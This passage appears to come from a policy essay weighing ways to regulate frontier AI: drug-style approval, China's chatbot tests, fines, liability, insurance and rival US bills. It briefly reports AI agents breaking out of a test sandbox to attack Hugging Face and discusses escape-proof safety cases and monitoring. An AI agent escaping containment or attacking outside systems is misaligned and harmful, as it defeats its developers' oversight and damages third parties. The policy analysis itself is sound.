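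Officials who approve drugs have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve a harmful drug, everyone can see the victims, but the people who die waiting for a good one rarely know it exists. An official deciding whether to allow the release of an AI model would face the same imbalance.

Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that it fell abroad too. In a 1978 study, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. That leaves roughly a twofold drop that could be due to the American rules.

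Peltzman also counts a slight variation on an existing tranquilliser the same as the first treatment for a fatal disease, and some of the missing drugs were surely such variations. His evidence on quality is weaker still, because it relied partly on what doctors kept prescribing, and doctors had been prescribing many of those 1,051 ineffective products.

The amendments probably kept some good drugs from patients, though fewer than Peltzman thought. They also produced a large body of controlled trials that doctors can use to choose treatments, a benefit that counting new drugs doesn't measure. Some of the delay was avoidable. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and typical review times fell by about half within a decade.

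Approval can also entrench large companies. Drug trials cost so much that a small company with a promising drug often sells it to a large one. SB 53 exempts small developers from most of its duties, but if an AI approval law exempted them, a small company with a dangerous model would need no permission. It would be better to charge fees in proportion to revenue and have the regulator do much of the testing, so that a newcomer doesn't need a big compliance department.

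### China's tests for chatbots

China already requires something close to permission for public chatbots. Its Interim Measures require companies to assess any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Although the process is formally a filing, officials also test the model, and companies wait for them to accept the filing before launching. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after clearing this process.

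A technical document from February 2024 sets out what the company's own assessment must cover and gives unusually precise pass marks. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
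|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last line is a sensible safeguard against a model that passes by refusing everything, and testers elsewhere could copy it.

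The tests hardly address catastrophic risk. The 2024 document tells companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help with biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. Its pass mark, which allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, might be tolerable for censorship but would be far too low for questions about making a virus more contagious. The Interim Measures also exclude systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a break-in by agents during an internal test.

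China has shown that officials can run a permission system for AI without halting the industry. Its regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, and in January of that year the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning models on several benchmarks. This record complicates House Speaker Mike Johnson's objection that if the United States "hyper-regulate[s]" AI, "we'll lose the race to China", as reported in The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. Johnson could fairly answer that a serious test for weapons or loss of control would take longer than a test for forbidden opinions.

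### Permission to continue a training run

Drug approval and the Chinese tests happen just before a product's public release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while still being tested. In September 2026 OpenAI itself said that developers should have to produce safety cases before frontier training runs continue, which would move the check into development, when the danger begins.

Nobody has settled what such a case should contain. Larkfield might claim that its half-trained model cannot leave its test environment, and support this with results from hackers it hired to try to break out. It might also claim that staff would notice an escape within an hour, and support that with records of drills. A regulator could then ask for more evidence or refuse to let the run continue, as Britain's offshore regulator could with an oil platform.

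OpenAI presumably trusted its sandbox before July, so it could have written a confident safety case for it. Requiring a safety case would help only if someone outside the company tried to prove it wrong.

A company might respond to a rule about training by moving its training runs to another country. A rule about sales is harder to avoid, because a developer can leave California's data centres more easily than it can give up American customers. Legislators could therefore ban the sale of any model trained without an accepted safety case, wherever the training took place. Such a ban would not affect a developer that used the model only internally and abroad, though few could afford to train a frontier model without American or European customers.

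A permission rule can also go out of date. The drug law has lasted more than 60 years partly because it requires evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" but lets the FDA and the company choose the trials. An AI law could likewise list the claims a developer must prove and let the regulator update the tests every few months.

### How big a fine has to be

Fines leave the decision to the company and try to make the dangerous choice unprofitable. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard analysis in 1968. A company that cares only about money obeys a rule if

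p × F > S,

where p is the chance that it gets caught and punished, F is the fine, and S is what it saves by breaking the rule. Larkfield faced this calculation earlier with a $10 million fine.

Suppose a much bigger developer, with revenue of $40 billion a year, has a new model that fails a safety test. Delaying the launch to fix the problem would cost $400 million in profit. Its lawyers put the chance of punishment at one in ten and assume the highest possible fine for a single violation.

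| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fine, F | $1 million | 3% of revenue, or $1.2 billion |
| Time the company needs to earn that revenue | 13 minutes | 11 days |
| Expected fine, p × F | $100,000 | $120 million |
| Chance of punishment that would deter it | None is high enough | More than one in three |

Neither fine is large enough at those odds, but the EU's comes much closer. It would deter the company from skipping precautions that cost up to $120 million. Under SB 53, the expected fine would match a saving of $400 million only if the company were certain to be punished for 400 separate violations, or had a one-in-ten chance of being punished for 4,000.

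An expected fine of $100,000 under SB 53 gives a company a financial reason to publish a report that costs $50,000 to write, but not to delay a launch. This may help explain why the state law's visible effects have been mainly documents.

A regulator can increase p instead of F. If inspections made punishment certain, the EU's existing fine would be three times what the company saved. Raising the fine alone can backfire, because it gives companies more reason to hide incidents. Daily fines help because they grow while a company stalls. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* summarises a July bill that would fine developers at least $100,000 for each day they kept an unregistered model available. The $40 billion company earns about $110 million a day, so a court would have to go well above that minimum to deter it.

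Becker's formula leaves out much of what a company fears. A judge can order the company to change how it works, which is what California is seeking in its lawsuit against OpenAI. An authority can also shut it out of a market. If Europe provides a fifth of the company's revenue, or about $22 million a day, it would lose more in 55 days off the European market than it would pay under the AI Act's highest fine. Customers and staff may also leave after a scandal. The formula also leaves out managers who obey the law simply because they believe they should.

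The formula also treats the company as one person making a calculation, but the manager who takes the risk may have collected a bonus and left by the time shareholders pay the fine. Penalties on individuals address this better. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would allow criminal as well as civil penalties for companies that don't comply, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

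### When victims can make a developer pay

With liability, the amount depends on the damage, and victims or their lawyers do much of the detection. Under negligence, the usual American rule, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented on average. If a flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected harm is

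0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million,

so a company that refuses to spend $40 million on removing the flaw is probably negligent.

If the precaution costs $200 million instead, skipping it is reasonable under this test, and the victims bear their own losses. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it was careful. It would still skip the precaution, since $200 million is more than the expected damages. But because it would have to pay those damages, it might decide not to release the model at all. A negligence rule gives it much less reason to make that decision.

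Strict liability also means a court does not have to decide what reasonable care is for a technology with no agreed standards. The objection is that a developer would pay for harms it could not have prevented, and might withhold useful models. This objection is stronger for a general chatbot, whose benefits go mostly to people other than the developer, than for an experiment on an agent with its safeguards removed.

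### What SB 1047 would have added

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut the model down.

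If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's limit. The bill didn't give injured members of the public a new right to sue, though a breach of the duty it set out might have helped them in an ordinary negligence case.

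Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is a good argument against the bill's threshold but a weaker one against a duty of care, which legislators could have applied to more developers.

### Proving that the model did it

A victim also has to prove that the harm would not have happened without the company's failure, and this may be the biggest weakness of liability for AI. Suppose a terrorist has a 10% chance of making a working weapon alone and a 15% chance with advice from a chatbot. If the attack succeeds, the chance that the advice made the difference is

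(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3.

American civil courts usually require a probability above one half that the defendant caused the harm, so the victims lose, even though the chatbot made a successful attack 50% more likely. In a real case nobody would know these percentages. The attacker may have used several models as well as ordinary textbooks, and the developer holds the chat logs. If the attacker ran a downloaded model at home, there may be no logs.

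Courts have relaxed this requirement before. In 1980 California's Supreme Court heard the case of a woman whose mother had taken DES, a drug that caused cancer in some daughters of its users. She couldn't tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills. The court let her claim damages from the companies she had sued in proportion to their market shares. But DES was much the same whoever made it, whereas one chatbot may refuse a request that another answers.

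The EU's revised Product Liability Directive changes the rules of proof and treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a judge may presume that a defect caused the harm, as long as the victim shows that this is likely. The directive is too new to have produced results for AI.

Causation should be easier to prove when an AI agent does the damage itself, because the victim's own servers may record the attack. It is then harder to establish whether anyone broke a law, since many laws depend on what a person knew or intended. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would address this by making developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person.

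### Who could insure a catastrophe?

Even a victim who can prove everything may not get paid. Imagine a developer worth $20 billion that could prevent a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster by spending $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million, so the money would be well spent. But the company can lose only the $20 billion it has, which makes its own expected loss

0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million,

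and it saves the $50 million. The worse the possible disaster, the less liability alone does to prevent it.

Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer that has to pay claims has reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been no catastrophic AI claims yet. Since January 2026, standard policy forms in the United States have let insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. The worst damage might also be too large for the industry to cover, as Anthropic has warned.

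American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by combining insurance with a shared fund. Each plant must buy about $500 million of private cover. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, every reactor owner must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Liability stops there unless Congress decides otherwise, so the public bears the risk of any larger loss. A similar fund would give AI developers a financial reason to care about each other's safety. But there are only a few frontier developers, so each would have to contribute much more, and a disaster that bankrupted one might leave the others short of money too.

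### The Senate bill and the White House accord

Since the break-ins, two rival plans for frontier developers have emerged in Washington. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim propose binding rules in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to write safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

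Roll Call mentions no power for the board to refuse a release, which would make the 45-day period more like the 1938 drug law than the 1962 one. The 30-day deadline for ordinary incidents is twice as long as the one in California's SB 53. The standards could matter far more than the 45-day period or the incident deadline, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill appears to have made no progress since. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

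Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He was already negotiating a different bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they discussed making developers prove they take reasonable care, having government auditors test their products, and involving federal courts when the government wants to block a model. A judge would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but if the government has to win in court before it can stop a release, models of doubtful safety will reach the public before the case is decided.

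Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the strictest of these bills a year earlier, in 2025. It would require the most powerful models to go through tests run by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. PYMNTS adds that developers could not deploy a model until it met the testing programme's criteria, which amounts to prior approval in the full sense.

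The rival plan is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on the day Cruz objected. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. When reporters asked why the companies should regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

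The accord's advantage is that companies could start following it the next day. It also includes outside audits, which neither California nor New York requires. However, many companies did not keep their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, which was much easier to check than the accord's commitments. The FTC could bring a deception case against a company that falsely claims in public to follow the accord, but a company can avoid this risk by making fewer public claims.

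Schatz asked on the Senate floor whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. The pauses of 2026 show that they sometimes do, at least for a few weeks after an accident. But the accord gives nobody the power to extend a pause that a company wants to end.

The accord would also make a later law harder to evaluate. Its signatories said they would carry out the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress turns the four layers into law, anyone judging that law will need to know which companies had already adopted them.

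Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for binding rules. National Law Review expects frontier safety bills to gain momentum but says many may still fail, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, Trump can veto them, and Democrats disagree about the approach. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Commerce Committee, wants federal standards and independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

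Opponents of binding rules will also point to delays and compliance costs. The 45 days in Warner's bill need not delay a launch by that long, because the board could test a model while the developer is still testing it. Some legal scholars also expect automation to make compliance much cheaper, since AI can draft reports, sort incident logs and compare a company's records with the rules. Legislators could write a duty now that takes effect only when software can do most of the compliance work.

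Automation could plausibly reduce the cost of paperwork, which is the cheaper part of compliance. If Larkfield's reports cost $2 million a year and automation cuts this by 90%, the company saves $1.8 million, but it still loses $40 million in sales by holding back the unsafe model. Automation might shorten that delay by helping engineers find and fix the fault sooner. It will also let any company produce a long and convincing safety plan in an afternoon, so regulators will have even less reason to accept the plan as evidence of care.
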